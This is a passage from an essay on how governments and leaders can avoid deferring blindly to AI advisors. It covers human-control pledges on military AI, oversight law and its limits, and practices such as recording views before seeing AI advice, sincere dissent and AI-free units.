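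In 2026 the two countries went further in their public statements. After Xi visited the White House in September, the Chinese government stated in its summary that "AI must be kept under human control", and the US government used its own summary to announce a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification, and compares them to the voluntary measures with which the United States and the Soviet Union tried to reduce mutual suspicion.

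Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement covers much more than nuclear weapons, but a human can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Bessent even spoke of human involvement in "military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the Trump administration's term for AI). He was talking on television, so his exact words may mean little. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

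A treaty looks unlikely for now. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments readily disavow an AI that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, and in May a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House still thinks AI is one of the more promising subjects for new agreements, since the rivals share some fears.

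Keeping a person in the process can matter even if no rule requires her to think. Stanislav Petrov could doubt the false alarm of 1983 only because the Soviet system put an officer between the satellites and the leadership. But having a person there protects against a machine that acts alone, not against a leader who defers to its advice, often with only minutes to decide.

### Training people to resist automation bias

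The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, comes closer to calling for judgement. It urges states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they understand its limits, make judgements that fit the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It isn't legally binding, and no outside body checks the training. A May 2025 draft by a United Nations group on autonomous weapons also calls for measures to detect and correct automation bias.

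There is some reason to think training works. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, though their training may not have been the cause. Kahn argues that just placing a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. She prefers the American policy of requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can vary with the task. She thinks the armed forces are well placed to apply this policy because they can test their systems and drill the people who use them, though a prime minister's office can't put the prime minister through such drills.

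An easy way to compare these rules is to ask whether a leader or official would satisfy each one by signing an AI's recommendation without reading it.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Would an unread signature comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, general duty | Makers of high-risk AI in the EU, mostly from December 2027 | Probably, if the signer could have overridden the system |
| Article 14, two-person check | Users of remote biometric identification, with exceptions | No |
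| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Nobody legally | Arguably, since the human still gives the order |
| Section 1638, 2025 defence act | The US government, as a matter of policy | Yes, if people then carry out the order |
| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | Nobody legally | Yes, on Bessent's wording |
| Political Declaration | Endorsing states, voluntarily | Not in spirit, but nobody would check |

### Does the Constitution require a president to think?

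A constitution might require more of a leader than these rules do. DiNapoli asks whether a president who defers to an AI gives up a duty that only the president may perform under Article II of the US Constitution, which sets out the president's powers. Article II makes only the president commander in chief. The president also swears to "faithfully execute" the office, which might imply a duty to exercise independent judgement.

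DiNapoli cites *McElrath v. United States*, an 1880 Supreme Court case in which a Marine Corps lieutenant sued for his pay after the Navy secretary dismissed him. The Court remarked that the president has to perform some official acts personally. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch normally follows, has taken the same view. It concluded, for example, that only the president may decide whether to approve a bill. In a 2005 opinion, the office added that once the president has decided to sign a bill, an aide may put the president's signature on it.

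This principle would probably stop a president from ordering that an AI's choice to sign or veto each bill take effect automatically. It is much less likely to stop a president from reading the AI's recommendation and always following it. Presidents have long relied on lawyers and generals, and nobody says that a president who always follows the White House counsel's advice on vetoes has delegated the veto. The worry about deference is how the president reaches a decision, but *McElrath* and the opinions concern who makes it. DiNapoli leaves the question open, and also doesn't settle whether an AI agent that replaced a Cabinet member would count as an officer of the United States.

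Even if the Constitution does require independent judgement, a court could hardly enforce it. In a long dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards, the Supreme Court held in 1936 that the agriculture secretary had to consider the evidence himself before setting the fees, although his assistants could sift it first. Lawyers later questioned the secretary about how much of the record he had read, but in 1941 the Court said that the lower court should not have allowed this.

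A president would be even harder to question. Someone would first have to show that the decision had harmed them in a way a court could remedy, and judges often leave war and diplomacy to the elected branches. The president could also claim executive privilege over the conversations with the AI. Even if judges saw all of them, they would need a standard for how much thought is enough. Ten minutes might be plenty for one decision and negligent for another. A president who followed good advice after thinking hard would also leave much the same record as one who followed it without thinking.

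The dispute over Joe Biden's autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature, shows that it can be hard to establish even whether a president made a decision. In 2025 Trump and House Republicans alleged that aides had used the autopen to sign pardons and other documents without Biden's real approval. Biden replied that he had made the decisions himself. Witnesses and emails can help to settle that question, but they would be less help in showing whether he had weighed a recommendation properly.

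Courts can sometimes look past a formal decision-maker when there are many similar cases. EU law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. The court held that producing a score could itself count as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even though the bank makes the final choice about the loan. In practice, a low score almost always led to a refusal. Aghion and Tirole draw a similar distinction between formal and real authority. But the judges could rely on a pattern across many loans, and a president makes too few similar decisions about war to provide such a pattern.

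Congress doesn't need such a pattern to act. It could impeach a president for abdicating the office to an AI, though conviction takes two-thirds of the Senate. It could also refuse to pay for a presidential AI system unless the system kept its prompts, outputs and logs, as DiNapoli suggests. Legislators could then at least see what the president had asked and what the AI had recommended, though the condition wouldn't cover a free chatbot on the president's private phone.

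### Ben Green's objection

Johannes Walter, an economic researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says many people think they can stop worrying about an AI if a person looks over its decisions. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes the fullest case against this belief. It reviewed 41 policies on how governments use algorithms. Some banned fully automated decisions, and others required that people keep discretion or that human oversight be "meaningful".

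Green found that these policies assume people can do the oversight asked of them, which experiments contradict. He argued that the policies can do harm by making faulty or controversial systems look acceptable. An agency can answer any complaint about its algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and if the system fails, that official takes the blame instead of the people who bought or built it.

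Poland's job centres fit this description. The labour ministry could truthfully say that clerks had the final say over which group each unemployed person was put in, although they hardly ever used that power. A government that adopted an AI strategic advisor could reassure voters in the same way. If the law said that the prime minister makes every decision, parliament might accept an advisor it would otherwise have rejected.

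Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. It would have to show that using one is appropriate and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned, before the public or its representatives approved it. This would work reasonably well for a benefits office, which can test its staff on past cases. The standard would be very hard to meet for advice on war, where nobody knows the right answers. Applied strictly, it might forbid such advice, including advice that would have prevented a disaster.

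### Why it helps to name a decision-maker

A rule that requires a human to decide may be worth having even if it doesn't improve decisions, because it settles who has to answer for them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry could criticise the decision against a circuit-breaker lockdown in September 2020 because everyone knew that Boris Johnson had the power to order one. If a law had let an AI set the restrictions, the inquiry would have had to divide responsibility between the ministers who adopted the AI, the officials who chose its objectives and the company that built it. Each could have blamed the others, and voters might not have known whom to remove from office.

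Green could reply that naming one person lets everyone else escape responsibility. This is a serious problem when the person named is a clerk or junior officer, who is likely to become Elish's moral crumple zone. It is less serious when that person is a head of government, who chose to use the advisor and could have stopped. It is probably best to hold the leader responsible for the decision and the company responsible for defects in the system, so that neither can use the other as an excuse.

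But if voters and inquiries punish a prime minister more for wrongly overriding the AI than for wrongly following it, a rule that names her as the decision-maker gives her a stronger reason to do what the AI recommends.

### What the rules can change

A right to override the AI does little to counter habitual deference, because leaders already have that right. If a prime minister has stopped checking her AI's advice after two hundred good recommendations, she is still free to refuse the next one, and a law confirming this would give her no new reason to check it.

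Fear of blame depends more on how the rule works. Judges in Kentucky and clerks in Poland had to give a reason only when they departed from a recommendation, which made agreement the easier choice. A legislature that wants officials to use their judgement could also require a reason when they agree, at least for grave decisions. Officials would be tempted to copy the AI's reasons, as most of the analysts did in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial. The requirement would therefore remove a penalty on disagreement, but it would not guarantee that officials thought about the decision.

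International rules could help most by reducing haste. In the earlier example of North and South, an agreement would let each state keep its ten hours of checking without falling behind the other. Each would still have to trust that the other was complying, and outsiders can't easily observe how long a state spends checking. An inspector might be able to confirm that a launch system needs a human to turn a key, but not that anyone had spent ten hours debating whether to turn it. The 2026 dialogue between Washington and Beijing could help by letting each side explain its procedures, if both are willing to discuss them.

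Lost skill is the hardest of these problems for such rules to fix. A law can require a person to make the decision even after that person has lost the ability to decide well. The AI Act's requirement that overseers be competent is more promising, because it gives organisations some reason to keep training people. Applied to a foreign ministry, it might protect the junior posts in which officials learn to draft and criticise policy. But the EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and those rules wouldn't cover a foreign ministry's advice on war. No country requires its head of government to pass a test of competence before taking office, and few voters would want officials to set one.

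## Practices that keep a second judgement alive

A leader can keep forming her own judgement without a law, by changing how her office works. For example, she can have her advisers write down their views before any of them sees the AI's. Nobody has tested such practices in a head of government's office, so the evidence comes mostly from online volunteers, doctors and one Israeli intelligence unit.

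### Writing down a view first

The simplest practice is to hide the AI's recommendation until people have recorded their own. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes this for accountants, who would write down a conclusion, the main evidence for it and their confidence from 0 to 100 percent. A prime minister's advisers could do the same in half a page.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested interfaces of this kind on 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw its advice at once, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

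| | Found the right ingredient, all questions | Found it when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Advice shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Answer first, click or wait | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The three interfaces that made people think kept the AI's average benefit and reduced the harm it did when it was wrong. But people without the AI still did much better on the questions it got wrong. The interfaces did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a short wait.

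People also tended to dislike the interfaces that protected them best. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy hard thinking, which is a problem if the leaders most likely to defer don't enjoy it.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions work in which such designs made automation bias worse. People can also move well away from a view they have recorded once they see the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists' final estimates were on average about halfway between their earlier estimates and the AI's, whether or not the change was an improvement. Someone who has written down a wrong answer may instead feel bound to defend it.

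Recording a view before seeing the AI's should do more to counter fear of blame. In the earlier example of sanctions against a foreign bank, the minister would have known that her analyst and adviser had doubts if both had done this. Mock jurors were also more forgiving of a radiologist who had read the scan once without the AI.

Recording a view takes each person between ten minutes and an hour. The practice becomes less useful when busy people start guessing what the AI will recommend and writing that down, or looking at its advice first. An office can check for this. If advisers are right 70 percent of the time and the AI 90 percent, the advisers must disagree with the AI in at least 20 percent of yes-or-no decisions. If the advisers' recorded views match the AI's 95 percent of the time, they have either become much better or started copying.

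A leader could also ask the AI for information without a recommendation. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between sending medical help and sending the police to a mental health crisis. They chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men when a biased AI recommended what to do. When the AI only flagged features of the case, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they had been without it. A leader who asks only for information, however, also loses the AI's good recommendations.

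### Advisers who really disagree

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the political scientist George (1972) proposed that a president should have advisers argue for competing options in a managed debate. The manager must make sure each serious option has an advocate, make up for differences in the advocates' resources, and correct breakdowns in the process before they affect the choice. AI could help even out resources, because a small ministry can now produce an analysis as detailed as the defence ministry's.

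An easier method is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured plan. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared this with sincere dissent in a 2001 experiment. Groups with a person who really disagreed produced more and better solutions than groups in which someone played the part, even when the role-player privately held the view they were arguing for. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't properly argue with someone who is pretending, and that a sincere dissenter makes it easier for others to speak up, even if the dissenter is wrong.

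An AI that argues against its own recommendation on request is also playing a part. It may still find a fact that everyone missed, and find it in seconds. But it won't follow up a week later, as a worried human adviser might, to check whether anyone has read its objections.

Assigning someone to play devil's advocate helps somewhat against conformity but is hard to do well, according to *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a review of three decades of research. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared this method with a structured debate between opposing positions in 25 groups. The groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but took longer.

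Israel has the best-known permanent devil's advocate unit. After Egypt and Syria surprised the country in 1973, a commission of inquiry recommended a unit in military intelligence to challenge accepted assessments. Fifty years later, it consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024). In September 2023, the month before Hamas's 7 October attack, the accepted assessment was that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The head of the unit argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. The Times of Israel reports, in *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, that he sent this warning to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September and presented it at two intelligence meetings that week.

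The account comes from a letter the officer wrote two months after the attack, though the written warnings would be easy to check. By his own summary, he based his case on political trends, such as Israel's improving relations with Saudi Arabia, and not on the attack drills that border sentries were reporting. A former head of the unit told The Cipher Brief that strategic warnings must draw on every kind of source. A better-staffed unit might have combined the political trends with the sentries' reports, but Hanauer and Connell doubt that any number of staff would have persuaded commanders who were so sure. No senior official is known to have asked for a sceptical review of the intelligence until the early hours of 7 October.

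The unit could make its superiors hear an objection, but it couldn't make them answer it. A leader who sets up a similar unit could require her council to reply in writing to each objection and say what evidence would change its mind. Even then, colleagues may learn to discount a unit whose job is to disagree. A sincere dissenter is harder to discount, but an adviser who often disagrees with the leader may not last long in the office, whereas she can appoint a devil's advocate whenever she likes.

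### Asking several AI models

Bryson writes that when she uses AI for something difficult, she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries, much as she would ask people from different academic backgrounds. This takes minutes and costs little, but it works only if the models make different mistakes.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. Checking one model's advice against another's may therefore become less useful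 as models improve.

The same happens with forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions about events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging this many independent forecasters:

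n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent models, while three people with a correlation of 0.2, within the range Spiro cites for human forecasters, are worth about 2.1 independent people. The models were older, and part of the correlation comes from the questions, because any two forecasters who sensibly think an event unlikely will both be wrong if it happens.

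Some errors that models appear to share are mistakes in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

A leader should compare several models' answers to find disagreements that need a closer look, rather than to take a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. But at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer at most 1.6 percent of the time. Agreement about a blockade should reassure a leader less than agreement on that test, because questions about war have no known correct answers and the models may share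 an assumption that no exam tests.

A second model could also help an official who is afraid of blame, since he can cite it when he rejects the first one's advice. Adding a second model doesn't seem to make people give their own views much less weight. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw advice and then revised their forecast. Their first forecast kept roughly 35 percent of the weight whether the advice came from a company AI alone or from both a company AI and a personal one.

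Secrecy is the main obstacle for governments that want a second opinion from a different model. Officials can't paste intelligence reports into a foreign company's chatbot, so for the gravest questions they may have to choose between two or three similar models from the same country.

### Practising without AI

In 1998 the US Naval Academy dropped its course on navigating by the stars because satellite navigation was much more accurate. It brought the subject back in 2015 out of concern that an enemy could hack or jam the satellites. Officers trained to use a sextant could still find their position if the satellites failed, though less accurately.

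Airlines face a similar problem. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that constant use of automatic systems does not reinforce pilots' manual skills. It encouraged airlines, but did not require them, to let pilots fly by hand when their workload is low.

A leader's office could set aside half a day a month in which staff work through an old or invented crisis without AI, choose a course of action, and only then compare it with the AI's. For 20 people this would take 960 hours a year, a little over half a full-time post. Airline pilots in Casner's study had kept their hand-flying skills but lost track of where they were, so it matters more for advisers to practise working out what the problem is and what could go wrong than to practise drafting memos unaided.

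The evidence that this would preserve political judgement is weak. Go players improved in the age of AI partly because their matches ban it, but a monthly exercise is much weaker practice than a career of matches. The two colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether doctors keep their skill when they work without AI part of the time, so it is unclear whether part-time practice is enough. In Oberman's equation, practice should make reliance fade faster, but nobody knows by how much.

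Practice sessions are easy to cancel because skipping them does no immediate harm. The US Naval Academy went without its celestial navigation course for 17 years while satellite navigation worked. In a leader's office, the most senior people will probably stop attending first, even though they will have to make the decisions if the AI fails.

### A unit that never uses the AI

A government could go further and keep a small staff that works on real decisions without AI. The staff would stay in practice, and the government could compare their record with the AI's to see whether the AI does better.

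Reserving whole decisions for such a unit would make it simple to compare with the AI, but could lead to more mistakes. Suppose a government makes 400 decisions a year, and a lottery sends 40 of them to staff who are right 70 percent of the time instead of to an AI that is right 90 percent of the time. The government would have about a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference within a year, provided someone could tell which decisions were right, but it would make about eight extra mistakes. It would do better to have the unit and the AI work on the same 40 decisions in parallel, then choose between their answers.

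*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a method in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and, if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 judgements from ten earlier datasets, on tasks such as spotting skin cancer and fake videos. The method was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice in the usual way. The second person was needed in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task.

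This method protects less well against the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. The method did better overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time and the people who received the AI's advice had stuck to their own answers. A leader who has come to defer is instead too ready to accept the AI's answers.

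For her, a second person is more like insurance. Suppose she and a member of the AI-free unit are each right 70 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, all errors are independent, and she follows the majority of the three.

| How often the AI is right | Always following the AI | Following the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 74% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% |
| 99% | 99% | 91% |

With an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, she makes about 3 fewer right decisions in 100. If someone has tampered with the AI and its accuracy has fallen to 60 percent, she makes about 14 more. The practice is worthwhile as insurance if she thinks there is more than about an 18 percent chance that this has happened without her noticing. With an AI that is right 99 percent of the time, she makes about 8 fewer right decisions in 100, which few leaders would accept for long. People and AI also share some errors,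 so in practice she would get less protection than the table shows.

She could instead have the unit record its answers without giving it a vote. She would then lose no accuracy and could still investigate if the unit began to disagree with the AI more often. She would have to pay the unit's salaries, and there is a danger that it would gradually stop being free of AI. Its members could use AI on their phones, and ambitious officials may not want a post where work takes ten times as long as it does elsewhere.

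### Waiting when a decision can wait

An office can also set a minimum time between receiving the AI's recommendation and acting on it, such as three days when delay would do little harm. In October 1962, Kennedy's advisers first favoured an air strike on Cuba, but four days of discussion led them to a blockade instead. The closest thing to a test with AI is an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which used a 30-second wait and so provides little evidence about waiting for days.

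Waiting helps only if someone uses the time. A minister who leaves the AI's paper in a tray for a few days and then signs it has still deferred to the AI. The delay should come with a task, such as hearing from an opponent of the plan or telephoning the ambassador.

Someone also has to judge which decisions can wait. The AI can help by estimating what the government would lose by acting on Thursday instead of Monday, but if it also recommends the policy, a person should check that estimate first. Exceptions will weaken the rule over time, because officials who want a quick answer will label their papers urgent. A leader could publish the share of decisions treated as exceptions each quarter, so that a rise from 5 to 60 percent would at least cause public embarrassment.

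### A sanctions decision in four days

Suppose a national security council must decide whether to freeze a foreign bank's assets. It has eight members, each with one adviser, and adopts three of the practices: recording views first, opposing advisers and a three-day wait. The hours below are invented but plausible.

| Step | Who does it | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: write a brief that gives the facts and no recommendation | 2 officials, 6 hours each | 12 |
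| Monday: record a view before seeing the AI's | 8 members and 8 advisers, 1 hour each | 16 |
| Tuesday: compare the views and choose two opponents | 1 council official, 2 hours | 2 |
| Wednesday: prepare the case for and the case against | 2 advisers with 2 colleagues each, 8 hours | 48 |
| Monday to Wednesday: check that waiting is still safe | The council official, 1 hour a day | 3 |
| Thursday: debate both cases and the AI's recommendation, then decide | 8 members and 2 advisers, 2 hours | 20 |
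| **Total** | **23 people** | **101** |

The recorded views help with the second practice, because they show who sincerely disagrees. Suppose five of the sixteen oppose the freeze, and one of them mentions that the bank pays for the country's gas imports. The council official can ask her to argue against the freeze, rather than asking a supporter to pretend to oppose it. If all sixteen agreed, the official could look for an opponent outside the council, as George allowed.

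Using this routine for the year's 20 most serious decisions would take about 2,000 hours, or a little more than one full-time post, and 60 hours of each member's time. Using it for all 400 would take 1,200 hours of each member's time, which no minister has. The council therefore has to choose which decisions get the routine, and it should not leave that choice to the AI alone.

### What a government under pressure would keep

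A government that competes with faster rivals may drop whatever slows it down, including a four-day routine like this one. This objection is strong, because safeguards can weaken even without pressure from a rival. Israel had every reason to fear surprise, but its unit shrank over fifty years and still existed on paper when it failed.

But only two of the practices necessarily slow decisions down: using opposing advisers, who need time to prepare, and waiting. A government competing with rivals would probably reserve both for decisions in which speed brings little advantage or a mistake would be catastrophic. The monthly exercise and the AI-free unit don't delay decisions, but they cost money, and a finance minister would find them easy to cut.

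Recording a view before seeing the AI's advice and asking several models both require so little that almost any government could keep them up. Asking several models is easier but does less, because it adds more AI advice and no human judgement. Recording a view can take as little as ten minutes, leaves the leader free to follow the AI, and shows later how often she disagreed with it and who was right. If a government would accept only one practice, recording a view is the best choice. It still needs people who can form a view worth recording, so over ten or twenty years it depends on some of the slower and more expensive practices.

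The ratings below are judgements from mostly indirect evidence.

| Practice | Habit | Fear of blame | Haste | Lost skill | Likely to survive competition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording a view first | Helps, with mixed results in tests | Helps, because doubts are on file before the AI's advice | Helps a little | Helps a little, through regular practice | Yes |
| Opposing advisers | Helps if the dissent is sincere | Helps if the leader protects dissenters | Needs time that a crisis may not allow | Helps | For grave decisions |
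| Several AI models | Helps when the models disagree | Helps a little, since an official can cite the second model | Adds only minutes | Doesn't help | Yes |
| Practice without AI | Helps a little | Doesn't help | Helps people who must decide quickly later | Probably helps most | Perhaps, but easy to cancel |
| An AI-free unit | Helps by revealing the AI's errors | Helps by putting a second view on file | Helps only if it can work fast | Helps its own members | Only if small |
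| Waiting | Doesn't help unless people use the time | Doesn't help | Helps if the deadline can move | Doesn't help | Where speed matters little |
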